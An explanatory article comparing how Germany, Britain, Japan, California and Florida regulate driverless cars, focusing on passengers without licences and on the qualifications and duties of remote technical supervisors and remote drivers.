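Florida allows a person without a driver's license to ride alone in a fully autonomous vehicle. State law does not require such a vehicle to have a licensed human operator, and its licensing rules do not apply while the automated system drives the car without a human operator. The passenger does not have to pass a medical test, but she would still need a car that can lawfully make the whole journey without a driver. In late 2026, first deliveries of such cars to private buyers were at best under way in limited areas.

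German law also allows people to own a Level 4 car in principle, but treats the owner much like a transport company. Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation known as the AFGBV, still had these requirements after an amendment in May 2026. If the 78-year-old woman owned such a car, she would have to:

- obtain approval for the roads on which it may drive itself, with a digital map and a description of what she will use it for;
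- have a suitable person take it for a test drive each day before use, and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and electronics;
- arrange a full inspection every 90 days and a separate official inspection every six months;
- appoint a qualified technical supervisor, unless she is qualified herself, and provide the rooms and computer systems for the job.

Whoever carries out the checks must have training from the manufacturer and either a master mechanic's qualification or an equivalent technical one with three years' experience. A carmaker could perhaps sell these checks as a subscription. But a daily test drive, which is reasonable for a shuttle bus that carries hundreds of people, would be excessive for a car used for two shopping trips a week.

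Britain's Act provides for cars with no user-in-charge, in which everyone on board is a passenger. A licensed operator must take responsibility for each journey, so a person who could no longer drive might use her own car under a contract with an operator. The government planned to open permits for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so private owners could not yet rely on it. Japan designed its Level 4 permit for transport services with an approved plan, and the permit does not suit a family car.

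The law may allow a person with dementia to travel alone in an automated car, but that doesn't mean she should. Even if the car drives perfectly, it can take her to an address where she lived twenty years ago. If the car has a steering wheel, somebody must also make sure she doesn't drive it herself when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, if a driverless car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor and sends data about the scene. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people and must go into a minimal risk condition instead. American companies say their cars already do not follow dangerous advice, but in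 Germany this is a legal requirement.

The supervisor must also switch off automated driving when the car signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about its equipment, and contact the passengers when it has stopped in a minimal risk condition. Before letting the car continue, the supervisor must investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the stopped car endangers traffic, removing it takes priority, and the supervisor can investigate afterwards using stored data.

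If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor has to drive the vehicle manually until somebody repairs the defect. The supervisor's job therefore includes more than giving advice, although it normally involves no steering.

Section 14 of the AFGBV sets four conditions for the job:

1. A degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aeronautical engineering, or a state technician's certificate in one of these fields.
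2. Successful training by the vehicle's manufacturer.
3. A driving licence for that class of vehicle.
4. Reliability, which the authority judges from a criminal record certificate and the driving registers. More than three penalty points rule a person out.

A supervisor therefore needs a formal technical qualification, but not necessarily a degree. The regulation provides no other route for experienced bus drivers or traffic controllers who lack that qualification.

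With the owner's consent, the supervisor may use other suitable people as assistants if they have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. Assistants need training from the manufacturer at least once a year, ending in a practical examination in which they deal with simulated breakdowns. They also need a driving licence if they will approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually. A company can therefore put one engineer in charge of a team of former drivers, provided the engineer remains responsible.

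The technical qualification makes most sense for investigating why a vehicle stopped. Someone has to work out whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a software error or an unusual obstacle, and a wrong diagnosis could send a defective car back into traffic. The qualification seems less useful for approving a route around a lorry or, as in Austin, checking whether a bus has its signals on. A bus company could reasonably object that Germany restricts the senior job to engineers when much of the daily work is closer to a dispatcher's. The rule on assistants answers part of that objection, but the company still needs to hire an engineer for the senior job.

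### How many vehicles a German supervisor may have

Section 14 requires the owner to show that somebody can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres at any time. If this is no longer certain, the authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area. The section sets no maximum number of vehicles for each supervisor.

"At any time" is a demanding standard if read literally. In the earlier calculation for a pool of 70 agents, a busy spell raised the average wait to 11 seconds. German authorities would have to decide whether that delay is a failure of supervision, because the regulation does not specify a limit in seconds. An outage like the one in San Francisco would be a clearer breach if cars waited minutes for an answer.

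The paperwork after each stop may limit the number of cars per supervisor more than the questions do. Suppose a company runs 100 cars, each goes into a minimal risk condition once a day, and each investigation takes 15 minutes (invented figures). The investigations would take 25 hours a day, more than three people could do in eight-hour shifts. If better software reduced the stops to one per car each week, they would take about three and a half hours a day. A fixed legal ratio would be the same in both cases, whereas the German rule lets a company assign more cars to each supervisor as the cars improve. However, an outsider can't easily tell when a company has assigned too many.

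The rule is stricter while a company is testing a driverless system on public roads. Its development plan must provide for a reliable technical supervisor who is on site and monitors the system constantly. This job resembles a safety operator's and has the same weaknesses that the Tempe crash exposed.

### Driving from a distance

Germany's separate regulation for remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It treats the remote driver as the driver and requires them to hold the appropriate licence. The vehicle does not need to be able to drive itself. A hire company might have a remote driver deliver a car to a customer's door for the customer to drive away.

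In Germany, the jobs of remote driver and technical supervisor therefore need different people. A good lorry driver with no technical qualification could become a remote driver but not a technical supervisor. An engineer who has a licence but rarely drives could become a technical supervisor, but might be a poor choice for steering a van through a town by video.

Remote driving might also help older people who cannot drive and live where no robotaxis run. But each moving car still needs its own remote driver, so this saves labour only between trips.

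### British, Japanese and Californian supervisors

In Japan, a company needs a permit from the prefectural public safety commission to run a Level 4 service without a driver. The permit, available since April 2023, covers services such as the carts in Eiheiji. The company must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. If the remote monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor has to end the automated driving. After a crash, they must make sure the emergency services know and somebody goes to the scene. The supervisor does not need a driving licence because they do not drive the vehicle.

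Britain's Act puts the main duty on the company that operates a car with no user-in-charge. The company needs a licence and must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and capable of running the service competently. The Act leaves the detailed conditions to regulations and does not itself require remote staff to have an engineering qualification. This gives a company more freedom than the German rules do, but the public learns less from the Act about who will assist the cars remotely.

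California relies on permits for companies and has some rules for their staff. Its testing regulations define a remote operator as someone with the proper class of driving licence and require the manufacturer to train that person. A state law that took effect in July 2026 concentrates on emergencies. Companies must provide a dedicated telephone line for the emergency services and let responders beside a car speak to a remote human operator. After an official request, a company has two minutes to start directing its cars away from an area. Waymo already had a hotline during the San Francisco power cut, so requiring one helps only if enough people answer it.

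| Person | Driving licence | Technical qualification or training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of Japan's limited licence | Yes | None |
| User of a Level 2 or Level 3 car | Yes | None |
| Passenger in a Level 4 service | No | None |
| German technical supervisor | Yes | Technical degree or certificate, and manufacturer's training |
| Assistant to a German supervisor | If driving or approving manoeuvres | Three years' relevant experience, and yearly training with an examination |
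| German remote driver | Yes | Training, but no engineering qualification |
| Japanese Level 4 supervisor | No | Training by the company |
| Californian remote operator, in testing | Yes | Training by the manufacturer |
| Staff of a British operator | Not fixed by the Act | Not fixed by the Act |

Remote assistance depends on how quickly a person can make sense of an unfamiliar street on a screen. A driving licence shows that somebody could once control a car, and an engineering degree shows that they understand how machines work, but neither measures that. Germany's yearly examination on simulated breakdowns comes closest to testing this skill, but it applies to the assistants, and section 14 does not require a yearly examination for their supervisor.
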